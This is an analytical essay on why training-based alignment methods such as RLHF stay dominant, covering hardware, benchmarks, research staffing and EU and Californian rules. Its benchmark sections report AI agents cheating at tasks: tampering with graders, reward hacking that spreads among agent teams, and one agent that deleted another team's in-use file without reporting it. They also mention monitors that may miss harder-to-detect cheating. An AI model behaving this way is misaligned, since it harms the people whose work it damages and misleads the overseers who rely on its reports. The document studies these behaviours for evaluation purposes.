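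Part of the reason was that ordinary processors of the time fetched data through a single narrow channel and worked through instructions one after another, whereas a neural network needs a huge number of simple multiplications that can be done in parallel. Some engineers built special computers for AI, but most of these were better suited to programs that reasoned with explicit logical rules, then the mainstream approach. The popular programming languages, LISP and Prolog, also suited logic better than neural networks.

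Graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies had developed for video games and animation, turned out to be good at this kind of multiplication. Like the batteries that revived electric cars, this missing part came from another industry. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

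Besides better hardware, researchers had much larger collections of images by then. Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether a particular idea would have succeeded on different machines. The example still shows that a method can look inferior for decades because nobody has the equipment to run it properly.

Hooker expected specialised AI chips to make unusual ideas even more expensive to pursue. A new chip typically cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to develop, and it was worth making only if its intended use would last more than three years. Companies therefore design chips for methods that already sell. Researchers who tried to train capsule networks, an unusual design for recognising images, found that the networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs, Google's AI chips.

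*Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025), a later paper on specialised chips, raises the same concern about language models. It reports that TPUs delivered 30 to 80 times more computation per watt on neural networks, which shows why companies want specialised chips. But Yazdanbakhsh, who works at Google DeepMind, warns that chips built around transformers, the design behind most current language models, could push aside alternatives such as text diffusion models. Yazdanbakhsh also points out that this concentration of effort has a benefit, since deep learning itself advanced quickly once researchers could use GPUs.

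For alignment, the hardware lottery matters most when a method needs a different kind of model. RLHF, AI feedback and DPO can all train the same transformer on the same chips. Hardware can also affect the choice between algorithms, though less strongly. PPO trains an additional network to estimate how well a reply is going, which doubles the memory it needs. Hugging Face attributes the shift towards GRPO and similar algorithms to this extra memory use, which becomes prohibitive when models write long chains of reasoning.

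### Which assets would carry over

The following table sorts a laboratory's assets by how much they could be reused with a different alignment method. The sorting is a rough judgment, since nobody has published an inventory with prices.

| Asset | Tied to one algorithm | Useful for most training methods | Useful for an approach outside training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned recipes | Group sizes, limits on updates | Knowledge of what makes long runs unstable | Very little |
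| Preference data | Very little | Training reward models, checking AI judges | Examples of behaviour that people object to |
| Environments and graders | Very little | Nearly all | Tests for any system that can act in them |
| Training libraries | The code for each algorithm | Code that generates replies and coordinates chips | Code that runs a finished model |
| Debugging experience | Typical faults of the algorithm | Signs of a badly chosen reward | Knowledge of how AI systems misbehave |
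| AI chips | Nothing | Nearly all | Depends on whether the system contains a neural network |

Very little of this know-how, software and hardware is tied to a single algorithm, which is consistent with each algorithm having been the favourite for only a year or so. Most of the value is in the middle column, which makes training as a whole harder to replace but not any particular version of it.

A company that has trained a reward model on 100,000 human comparisons could move to AI feedback by writing down principles, perhaps starting from its annotators' instructions, and having a model judge the replies. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, AI feedback changes the model through the same kind of algorithm as human feedback, so the company would keep its training code, recipes, environments and chips. It would need fewer annotators and could drop the old reward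 model. The 100,000 comparisons would still be useful for checking whether the AI judge agrees with people. The main new expenses would be writing the principles and finding out where the judge goes wrong.

Suppose the company wants to check a system against a formal specification, an exact mathematical statement of what the system may do. "Be candid about risky investments" would be very hard to state mathematically. It is easier to specify that an assistant that pays bills must never pay an account its owner has not approved, or spend more than £500 in a day.

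The simplest version is a small program that checks each payment before it goes through. The company still needs a trained model to read the bills and propose payments, so it keeps almost everything it has and adds the checker. The company could also use the checker's output as a reward, but that would be another form of training-based alignment.

Proving that the assistant itself will never attempt a forbidden payment is much harder. *AI Alignment Strategies* explains that the safety of neural networks is difficult to prove mathematically, so most approaches that aim for guarantees either avoid neural networks or depart considerably from the standard recipe. If the company had to replace its language model, it would lose its recipes, its reward models and the benefit of pretraining. It could still test the new system in its existing environments and draw rules from its records of past failures.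 It would have to buy or develop tools for writing specifications and proofs, and hire people who can use them.

An outside control that leaves the model in place can use most of the know-how, software and hardware built up around current methods, while replacing the model would mean losing much of it. This difference matters more than the one between human and AI feedback.

### How general tools lower the cost of trying something new

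Better software can also help alternative methods compete. The makers of the *verl* library (spelled veRL in Hugging Face's table) advertise that users can set up algorithms such as GRPO and PPO in a few lines of code. AI coding agents reduce the engineering work further. If these tools make every method easier to try, a laboratory's past investment in one method matters less.

The history of TRL supports this argument. When PPO was the main method, a learned reward model seemed essential. DPO required neither a learned reward model nor new replies generated during training. GRPO went back to generating replies during training, but often scored them with an automatic check instead of a learned reward model. Hugging Face concluded that any software built tightly around the original reward model would have become obsolete twice. TRL's developers therefore prefer to keep separate code for each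 method, even if this means repeating some of it, so that they can change one method without affecting the others.

Machine translation went through a larger change. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes how systems based on statistics about short phrases dominated the field for over a decade. Researchers had built good free software for these systems and spent years improving them. Some had experimented with neural networks since 2006, but few others adopted the idea until GPUs made larger networks practical. Neural systems then swept the annual translation contests within two years, and Google Translate announced its switch in 2016. Research on the older method quickly declined.

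A newer method replaced phrase-based translation despite a decade of accumulated know-how, so such know-how does not guarantee lock-in. But the newer method could learn from the same collections of translated text, it suited hardware already on sale, and translation contests made its superiority obvious. An alignment method that replaces the language model might have none of these advantages, and benchmarks designed around current methods could hide its merits.

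General training tools also have limits. All the libraries in Hugging Face's comparison adjust a model's weights, so they make a new reward or algorithm much easier to try than a system that needs no such adjustment. Someone developing a formal proof, for example, would use other software. Money spent on training tools therefore narrows the gaps between training methods but widens the gap between training and other approaches.

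### Who pays for improvement

The largest advantage of feedback training may be that companies would pay to improve it even if they cared nothing about safety, because it also makes their products more useful.

According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to improve R1's reasoning, then trained the model on 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 general ones. A final round of reinforcement learning made it more helpful and less harmful while maintaining its reasoning. An engineer who made reinforcement learning more efficient would have helped with both the reasoning and the alignment training. Environments that a laboratory buys to teach a model to use websites can likewise lead to better software for every later run, including runs meant to make the model safer.

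A method that contributes only to safety gets no such support, so the company bears the full alignment tax, meaning the money, time or capability it gives up to use a safer method. Suppose that improving either of two methods costs 10. Improving feedback training would bring in 15 from customers and a safety gain that the company values at 4, for a net benefit of 9. Improving the other method would bring in nothing from customers and twice the safety gain, worth 8, for a net loss of 2. The company therefore improves only feedback training, and the other method is no better the next year.

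Demand for useful products funds the learning that later makes an established method hard to catch up with, although that demand is not itself a kind of lock-in. Similarly, the US Navy funded the early development of light-water reactors because it needed reactors for submarines.

*AI Alignment Strategies* assessed seven alignment methods and found that a high alignment tax is a central weakness of Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Its developers would have to train it from scratch in an unfamiliar way, and for the foreseeable future it would probably be much less capable than ordinary language models. Debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge, is an uncertain case. It takes more resources than AI feedback because each judgment requires a long exchange, but it might become practical if a model replaced the human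 judge or if a small amount of debate were enough.

The methods with a low alignment tax, including RLHF and AI feedback, shared nearly all their weaknesses because they rely on the same training pipeline. The assessment was exploratory and did not measure any costs directly. If it is right, commercial spending goes mainly to methods that are likely to fail in the same circumstances.

Shared use also has limits as a source of safety. An environment that rewards a model for completing a restaurant order may not check whether the model misled anyone. The environment may give the company a better ordering assistant and better training software, but the company still has to pay separately for a grader that detects deception.

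A rival method's disadvantages in cost and performance could shrink if customers came to want what it provides. For example, a bank might pay extra for an assistant that provably cannot exceed a payment limit, and those sales could fund improvements to the method.

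## Benchmarks that favour the methods they were built around

AI researchers have to show that a rival method works, even if it is well funded. They usually do this with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. The people who write the tasks decide what counts as success, and a method that cannot be applied to those tasks gets no score.

Benchmarks also have increasing returns, because a score is more informative when many other papers report results on the same benchmark. Each paper that uses a benchmark therefore gives other researchers a reason to use it. Reviewers then start to ask for it, and researchers tune their methods to it. A law that required a particular test would add to this pressure.

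### The benchmark lottery

In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) argued that a method can seem superior because it suits the tasks a field happens to have settled on, much as an idea can win Hooker's hardware lottery. They tested this on SuperGLUE, then a standard benchmark that averaged a model's scores across eight language tasks. They re-ranked about 55 models using every possible selection of those tasks. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners, and almost 60 of the 70 rankings disagreed on the top three. All the models were strong performers, so some of these differences may reflect near-ties.

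Averaging also puts specialised methods at a disadvantage. Suppose method A scores 70 on each of four tasks, while method B scores 95 on the first two and 40 on the others. B's average is 67.5, so it ranks below A, even though B is better for anyone who needs only the first two tasks.

Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, involved comparing two or more pieces of text. Transformers are particularly good at this, and Dehghani and colleagues suggest that other, equally practical tasks might have encouraged different designs. Among papers on improving pretrained language models, they found that all those with more than 500 citations used GLUE. Researchers had also collected tricks for scoring well on it, such as training a model on one of its datasets before moving on to another, so a new kind of model that could not use these tricks was at a large disadvantage.

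Having no standard benchmark also causes problems. Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, have no agreed test, and Dehghani and colleagues found that researchers tend to choose test conditions that suit their own models. In one case, the same methods ranked in a different order when the measure changed. Dehghani and colleagues therefore want to keep benchmarks, but ask reviewers to use scores as a basic check on a new approach and not to reject the approach because it didn't come first.

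### What alignment tests require of an entrant

Reward-model benchmarks are the tests most closely tied to today's methods. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts. In most categories, each prompt comes with one good reply and three bad ones, and a reward model passes if it gives the good reply the highest score. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The benchmark can also test an ordinary chat model that is asked to judge the replies, so it covers AI feedback as well as human feedback. But the program described earlier that blocks forbidden payments cannot rank four replies, so it would get no score, however well it worked.

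Later work often keeps the format of pairing a chosen reply with a rejected one. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tests reward models for stereotypes and still uses the pairs from the first RewardBench. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) proposes a less common technique, based on a model's internal activations, and also reports how well the technique picks the chosen reply.

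Even for RLHF, these scores don't reliably predict how well training will work. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 replies, and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and the quality of the results. But when they used 17 reward models for training with PPO, those with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 worked about equally well, and some top scorers barely helped because they came from a different model family than the model being trained. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among the best reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF.

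Refusal tests send a system harmful requests and count how many it turns down. Jailbreak tests wrap such requests in wording meant to get round the safeguards. Both work on any system that can answer in text, however developers trained it. However, a developer who relies on an outside filter gets no credit for it if testers query the model alone. Some newer tests require more than text answers. For example, AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an AI agent completes, and it needs models with built-in support for using tools. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, could score only 19 of their 22 models on it.

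In an automated behaviour audit, an AI model reads the record of what another system did and labels any misconduct. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, uses this kind of monitor to check an agent's full sequence of reasoning and actions for cheating. A system that does not reason in words could still be audited this way, but the monitor could judge only its actions. Other audits place a model in a fictional situation, such as a company where it could blackmail someone, and record what it decides.

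Only the reward-model benchmarks require a component of the feedback pipeline. The others mostly require a system that behaves like a chat model or an agent built from one, and developers could in principle align such a system by other means.

### Safety scores that track capability

A test that any language model can take may still favour some methods if it mainly measures how capable the model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether many popular safety benchmarks mainly measure capability.

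They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score by combining 12 ordinary tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with each other at about 0.68 on average.

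| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 0.62 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
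| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track capability. They warned that this allows "safetywashing", in which a company presents a more capable model as a safer one.

These benchmarks could make a rival method look less safe than it is. Scientist AI would probably lag in capability, so it would likely do badly on tests like TruthfulQA, even if it were less likely to cause a disaster. A test whose scores correlate highly with capability can still be useful, because more capable models may really repeat fewer misconceptions. In such cases, Ren and colleagues advise working on problems that will not go away as models improve. All 26 of their models had gone through similar kinds of training, so the correlations cannot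 show how a system aligned in a very different way would score.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks that supposedly measured the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with others of their own kind, though the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Overall, a shared format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject. For example, a multiple-choice test of refusal gave rankings closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of refusal tests with written answers. The findings held for models from before and after October 2024.

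Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on three safety tests for agents. Llama-3.1-8B completed the least of AgentHarm's harmful tasks, but it was the worst at recognising harmless behaviour in R-Judge, a test in which models label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. AgentHarm's main score does not distinguish a model that refuses from one that tries and fails, so a weak model may look safer than it is.

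R-Judge's main score has a different flaw. About 52.7% of its records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record and is right 52.7% of the time. The benchmark combines these two rates into a score called F1:

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) ≈ 0.69

This is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models. Wang and colleagues also found that a small sample can be misleading. Among seven models, those better at recognising harmless records seemed more willing to do harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64), but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

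### Tests of outcomes

A test that measures only a system's effects on its surroundings could be used on almost any method. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds opportunities to cheat into programming tasks so that software can detect whether an agent used them. The test therefore needs no human or AI judge and no access to the agent's reasoning.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published test results on how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks. An agent might cheat by tampering with the program that scores it or by doing something it has no permission to do. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report this.

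Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also vary widely among Google's own models, with Gemini 4 Neon cheating in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

Differences this large should matter to a customer choosing an agent. They also show that models aligned through training can cheat very rarely or very often on the same tasks, so neither the 0.8% nor the 62.8% can be treated as the typical result of training models on rewards.

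The results still cannot be used to rank alignment methods. The leading companies all rely mainly on training, so the comparison is between versions of one approach. The models also differ in size, data, capability and how careful their developers were with graders, and any of these could explain a low cheating rate. If a first attempt at a completely different method cheated in 10% of runs, it would do better than some of these models and worse than others, which would reveal little about the method's potential. A fair experiment would align copies of the same pretrained model with different methods, spend the same amount on each, and test them all on the same scenarios.

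Circumstances can change how often a model cheats without any change to the model. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found that strict instructions not to cheat cut the overall rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) found that agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A company could therefore improve its results through better instructions or supervision without changing its alignment training.

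### When testing exposes the dominant method

Benchmarks can also reveal what is wrong with an established method and so help to replace it. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied two reward models that explain their choices in words. They scored 87.9 and 88.5 on RewardBench 2 and were about as close on two other benchmarks. Yet a chat model trained with the lower scorer kept improving, while the performance of a copy trained with the higher scorer collapsed.

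Lai and colleagues then checked the reward models' reasons as well as their choices. In one example, a user has frozen during a presentation. A reward model correctly chooses the kinder of two replies, but only because that reply has a bulleted list. Training on such judgments can teach a chat model to write lists instead of being kind. The reward model that led to the collapse gave a bad reason for 36.7% of its correct choices on RewardBench 2, compared with 20.1% for the other. Lai and colleagues then trained new reward models, giving credit only when both the choice and the reason were right. Chat models trained with these reward models did better.

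In this case, the standard benchmarks missed a failure that a better measure from the same field revealed. But the remedy was an improved reward model, so the test helped replace one version of RLHF with another. Machine translation is a better precedent for replacing a whole approach, because its annual contests compared the translations themselves, so neural systems could compete on equal terms. Most reward-model benchmarks could not offer equal terms to a method without a reward model.

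### Scoring methods for systems that do not exist yet

Some alignment methods are meant for supervising future systems whose work people will be unable to check, a problem researchers call scalable oversight. To score a method, they need to know whether the supervised system gave the right answer, but a task whose answers they can check themselves is unlike the tasks the method is meant for.

Researchers usually test oversight methods on stand-in tasks, such as difficult questions whose answers the experimenters know and the supervisor does not. Ren and colleagues found that two popular choices correlate strongly with capability. The correlation was 0.78 for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.89 for QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts. A technique that only makes a model better at answering questions can therefore be mistaken for better oversight. Success on these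 questions is also weak evidence that a method would work on a system that has learned to mislead its supervisors.

Better systems may make the measurements less reliable. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI warned that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of runs and a monitor catches 90% of these cases, so the measured rate is 9%. If its successor cheats in 16% of runs but the monitor catches only half, the measured rate falls to 8%, and the new model would appear slightly safer although it cheats more.

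Tests also reveal little about failures that nobody has thought of. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% covered only known risks defined in advance. Only two tested for entirely unforeseen risks.

Tests can miss very rare failures even when people know what to look for. If a system fails once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of finding nothing. A system with a mathematical guarantee against that failure would get the same perfect score. To see why the second system is better, a buyer would have to examine the proof and the assumptions behind it.

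## Researchers, funding and rules

People must develop a rival alignment method before anyone can test it. Most alignment researchers adjust or study today's language models, and newcomers have practical reasons to join them. Governments have also begun to write AI safety rules, which could reward better methods or protect the ones companies already use.

### How many people work on each approach

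Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* divides the field into dozens of research agendas. For most of them, it estimates the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs), each equal to one person working full time. Its "iterative alignment" category covers RLHF and similar methods.

| Agenda | What researchers do | Estimated FTEs | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjust models according to their outputs | Over 500 "in some sense" | Most of the industry |
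| Safeguards | Put filters and monitors around a finished model | Over 100 | Most of the big laboratories |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | Seek mathematical guarantees about outputs | 10–100 | Charities and public research bodies |
| Scientist AI | Build a system that predicts but has no goals | 1–10 | Charities, a private donor and a British government agency |
| Brain-like AI safety | Study how human social instincts work | 1–5 | The Astera Institute |

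Guaranteed-safe AI, Scientist AI and brain-like AI safety have between 12 and 115 FTEs combined. Iterative alignment therefore has at least four times as many people, and possibly more than forty times as many. These figures are rough because Arb's reviewers were not specialists in most of these areas, spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information.

A separate estimate, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), puts all of technical AI safety at about 600 FTEs, twice its author's estimate for 2022. The two estimates are inconsistent. If more than 500 of those 600 people worked on iterative alignment, fewer than 100 would remain for everything else, but AISI, METR and Goodfire, which mainly test models or study their inner workings, already account for 110.

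The two estimates differ mainly because they cover different jobs. Arb includes the post-training teams at most laboratories, whose members also make models more useful to customers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* includes only teams that work full time on safety or interpretability, and counts 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. An engineer who improves the reward model for a coding assistant could belong in Arb's total but not in the other one.

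Arb's figures also overlap because one person can work on several agendas. The review lists the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda under at least five. Even without iterative alignment, the lowest estimates for the other agendas add up to more than 700 FTEs.

The estimate of 600 is probably too low even by its own definition. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* guessed each organisation's size from staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. One reader replied that it left out dozens of organisations, and another thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people.

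Nobody can reliably calculate training's share of alignment work from these numbers, but they all show very few people working on the minority approaches. The smaller estimate has one full-time equivalent for brain-like AI safety, one for provably safe AI and ten for LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's organisation, which is developing Scientist AI.

More recent figures are for papers rather than people. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI and AI ethics conferences, to find out how far safety research deals with racism. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% of all papers to 6.4%. Over the whole period, 35% of safety papers were about interpretability, 19% about red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses) and 18% about alignment training. Alignment training's share is much smaller than in Arb's estimates,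 perhaps because companies publish little of their post-training work.

Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, although the number of papers rose from about 6 to about 8. Its share fell because almost all of the field's growth was in other topics.

### Why newcomers choose established methods

A newcomer to alignment research needs a mentor, a project they can finish and something to show a future employer. Many people enter through fellowships, in which an experienced researcher mentors them on a project for a few months. Mentors tend to offer projects in their own specialities, so if the field has many experts in fine-tuning and few in formal proof, more newcomers will learn fine-tuning than formal proof.

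A graduate with four months for a research project could fine-tune a free language model, test it on an existing benchmark and write up the result, even if it is disappointing. Or they could look for a mathematical definition of honesty, which might matter more but could easily produce nothing in that time. Someone who needs a job afterwards has a good reason to choose the fine-tuning project.

Newcomers can move quickly to a new question when they can study it with familiar tools, as happened with emergent misalignment. Researchers had found that training a model to misbehave on one narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave much more widely. Small teams could explore this by fine-tuning existing models, and Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 50 full-time people were soon working on it.

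Silva also found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, while about 1% studied people. Research that software can score quickly has an advantage when researchers face a conference deadline. It is unclear, though, whether reviewers reject other kinds of work or researchers seldom submit it.

Some research projects need data that only large companies have. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that outsiders cannot see most users' conversations with a model, reports of its failures or the data used to fine-tune it. Researchers who want to study these usually have to join or work with one of these companies.

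Company research is also cited more. Strauss and colleagues compared five AI companies with six American universities, splitting credit for joint papers. Company papers on generative AI averaged about 78 citations, against 22 for university papers. On safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the universities. The companies' papers may be better, or researchers may cite them because they use the companies' models. Either way, a student who picks a topic by reading the most-cited papers will often pick one that a company already works on.

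Published results then help researchers attract money, because a funder can judge an applicant with several experiments more easily than one with an untested idea. Without a grant, the idea may never be tested, and if the work depends on a single funder, as brain-like AI safety apparently does, one refusal could end it.

This feedback can preserve a method's lead without eliminating its rivals. Suppose 500 people work on an established method and 5 on a rival, and both groups grow by 21% a year, the rate *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates for technical safety staff. After five years the groups would have about 1,300 and 13 people, still a ratio of 100 to 1, even if the rival method were better. Similarly, in David's simplest urn, early draws fix each colour's share but both colours remain. The established method would take over completely only if its size let it recruit more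 than its proportional share, for instance because employers stopped advertising jobs in anything else.

### Evidence that AI research has narrowed

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, used Arthur's and David's ideas to ask whether AI as a whole was at risk of lock-in to deep learning. They identified the topics in a large collection of AI papers and measured how diverse those topics were. One of their measures, the Rao-Stirling index, works like this:

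diversity = the sum, over all pairs of topics, of (share of topic 1 × share of topic 2 × distance between them)

If a field has two unrelated topics at a distance of 1, and each has half of the papers, its diversity is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. If one topic has 90% of the papers, diversity falls to 0.09. Diversity also falls if the topics are similar, to 0.05 for two equally popular topics at a distance of 0.2.

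On this measure, AI research became much more diverse after 2012 and then stopped diversifying around 2017. Klinger and colleagues also drew equal-sized samples of papers with and without company authors, and the company samples were less diverse on every measure they used.

The evidence about individual organisations is weaker. In a comparison of 188 companies, universities and other institutions that allowed for the number of papers each published, the difference in narrowness between companies and the rest was statistically clear in only 5 of 18 versions of the analysis. Some of the most prestigious American universities, including MIT and Stanford, were among the narrowest institutions, so university researchers do not necessarily explore what companies neglect.

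Klinger and colleagues explain that individuals might narrow a field even when variety would benefit everyone, because whoever keeps an alternative available receives only a small part of the benefit. They cite a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers therefore have strong incentives to improve the dominant technology.

A later study, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026), compares the words and technical terms in pairs of papers from five disciplines, covering the years up to 2025. Computer science papers became steadily more alike from 2015, while physics and mathematics papers hardly changed. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the growing similarity to computer scientists concentrating on deep learning and generative AI. The trend began well before the public release of ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since about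 2021.

Neither study measures the variety of alignment methods, and researchers can share a vocabulary while disagreeing about what to do. Researchers have also abandoned older topics quickly. According to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), large language models went from almost nothing to the largest topic at major AI conferences within three years, overtaking reinforcement learning in 2024. Many researchers evidently switched because language models worked, despite habit and their existing expertise.

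### Whether effort simply follows promise

Researchers may favour training-based alignment for the same reason. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) gives this explanation some support. It reports that more capable models have also become better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications, although not by enough to match the higher stakes. A researcher could sensibly prefer improving a method with a record of progress to starting on one that has none.

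But hundreds of people have worked on the method for years, which could also explain its progress. Large teams and good results would appear together whichever caused the other. Other data could help show which did.

It would be most useful to measure the benefit of adding one more researcher to each approach. If researchers go where they can achieve most, moving ten of them from iterative alignment to Scientist AI should gain little or make things worse. If they stay with established methods because the jobs and grants are there, the move should bring a net benefit. Funders could compare what similar researchers achieve with similar grants, but they would need a way to score progress on very different problems, and they might have to wait many years for results.

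Some fellowship applicants narrowly miss a place with their preferred mentor and end up with another. If equally able fellows are still working on their respective mentors' topics five years later, chance influences what they study. That would show that researchers do not always move to whatever looks most promising, but it would not prove that the field as a whole has chosen badly.

How researchers respond to poor results would also be useful evidence. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported poor results from sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into understandable parts, and gave the work a lower priority. Yet Arb Research's 2025 review estimated that the wider agenda had 50 to 100 full-time equivalents, and listed 44 papers and other outputs. Many other researchers had continued, or at least finished what they had started. A count for 2027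 or 2028 would be more informative, because projects take time to end.

### What the rules require

A rule can specify a method, a test or an outcome. For example, a law could require companies to use RLHF, require a model to refuse 99% of the requests on a fixed list, or make a company liable whenever its system helps somebody build a weapon. A rule about methods could directly exclude an unfamiliar approach, and a rule about tests could do so by accident.

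The European and Californian rules and the companies' own frameworks mostly specify procedures, and none of them makes a particular training method compulsory:

| Rule | What a company must do | Where it could favour familiar methods | Could an unfamiliar approach comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Assess and reduce serious risks using the state of the art, and document the work | The meaning of "state of the art" | Yes, with evidence that it is at least as safe |
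| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | The duty to describe how it uses industry best practices | Yes, if the company explains it |
| Companies' own frameworks | Test for dangerous abilities and add safeguards above a threshold | The choice of tests | Usually, and the company can rewrite the framework |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to reduce the risks they pose. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Act's code of practice as voluntary guidance on how to comply. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter matters only to the few companies that provide such models.

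The chapter's examples of acceptable safety measures include fine-tuning a model to refuse requests, but also filtering its inputs and outputs, and techniques that provide quantitative safety guarantees. In *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025), the signatories also recognise that a company may achieve "equal or superior safety or security outcomes through alternative means". A company that relied on an outside control or a mathematical proof could therefore sign the code.

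Developers who use a new alignment method might have more to prove. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu says that companies should sometimes publish summaries of their safety work, but are exempt if a model counts as "similarly safe or safer". That phrase implies a comparison with another model, which is easier to make when the two have similar designs.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, leaves more to the company. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A company can face a penalty for breaking its own published commitments, but the law does not prescribe an alignment method. A developer could use an unusual method, though it would have the awkward task of explaining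 why the industry's usual practices did not apply.

Companies began writing such frameworks before any law required them. Silva observes that the frameworks focus on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and require extra safeguards when a model crosses a danger threshold. The threshold usually depends on what the model can do, and the company can often choose among filters, restricted access and further training. A company's managers can revise its framework, so the framework binds the company only weakly to its present methods.

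The frameworks may have more influence on research. Silva argues that they affect which evaluations people build, and that evaluations in turn affect what research can get funded and published. If companies need to test whether a chat model will help with a cyberattack, they will pay people to develop those tests. They have less need for a test of a system that is not a chat model and does not yet exist.

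If a law required government approval before a model's release, the wording of tests would matter more. Suppose a regulator required a model, tested alone, to refuse 99% of harmful requests. A company that relied on a separate filter would fail. If the regulator instead tested the complete product and limited how many dangerous answers got through, the same company could pass. The second rule is no more lenient, but it allows more ways to comply.

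### The argument over "state of the art"

The European think tank interface explains that very specific rules about a fast-changing technology can be out of date before they take effect, while vague ones leave companies unsure how to comply. Lawmakers therefore use broad phrases such as "state of the art" in the law and leave the details to a code of practice, which is easier to revise.

Much of the detail in the EU code came from AI companies. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* compared a draft of the code with companies' published documents and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the safety measures. Drawing on existing practice made the code easier to accept, but it also meant that the first official description of good practice resembled what large companies already did.

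Critics can argue that such a description reinforces itself. Regulators look at the leading companies to determine the state of the art. Smaller companies copy those practices because lawyers and auditors recognise them. The practices then become more common, which regulators can take as further evidence that they are the state of the art.

Even a small extra cost for using an unfamiliar method can have this effect. Suppose that demonstrating compliance costs 2 for a familiar method, because consultants have a template, and 10 for an unfamiliar one. A company would then choose the unfamiliar method only if it were worth at least 8 more to the company. If the first company to use it publishes its evidence, the next might pay only 4, so each company has a reason to let another go first.

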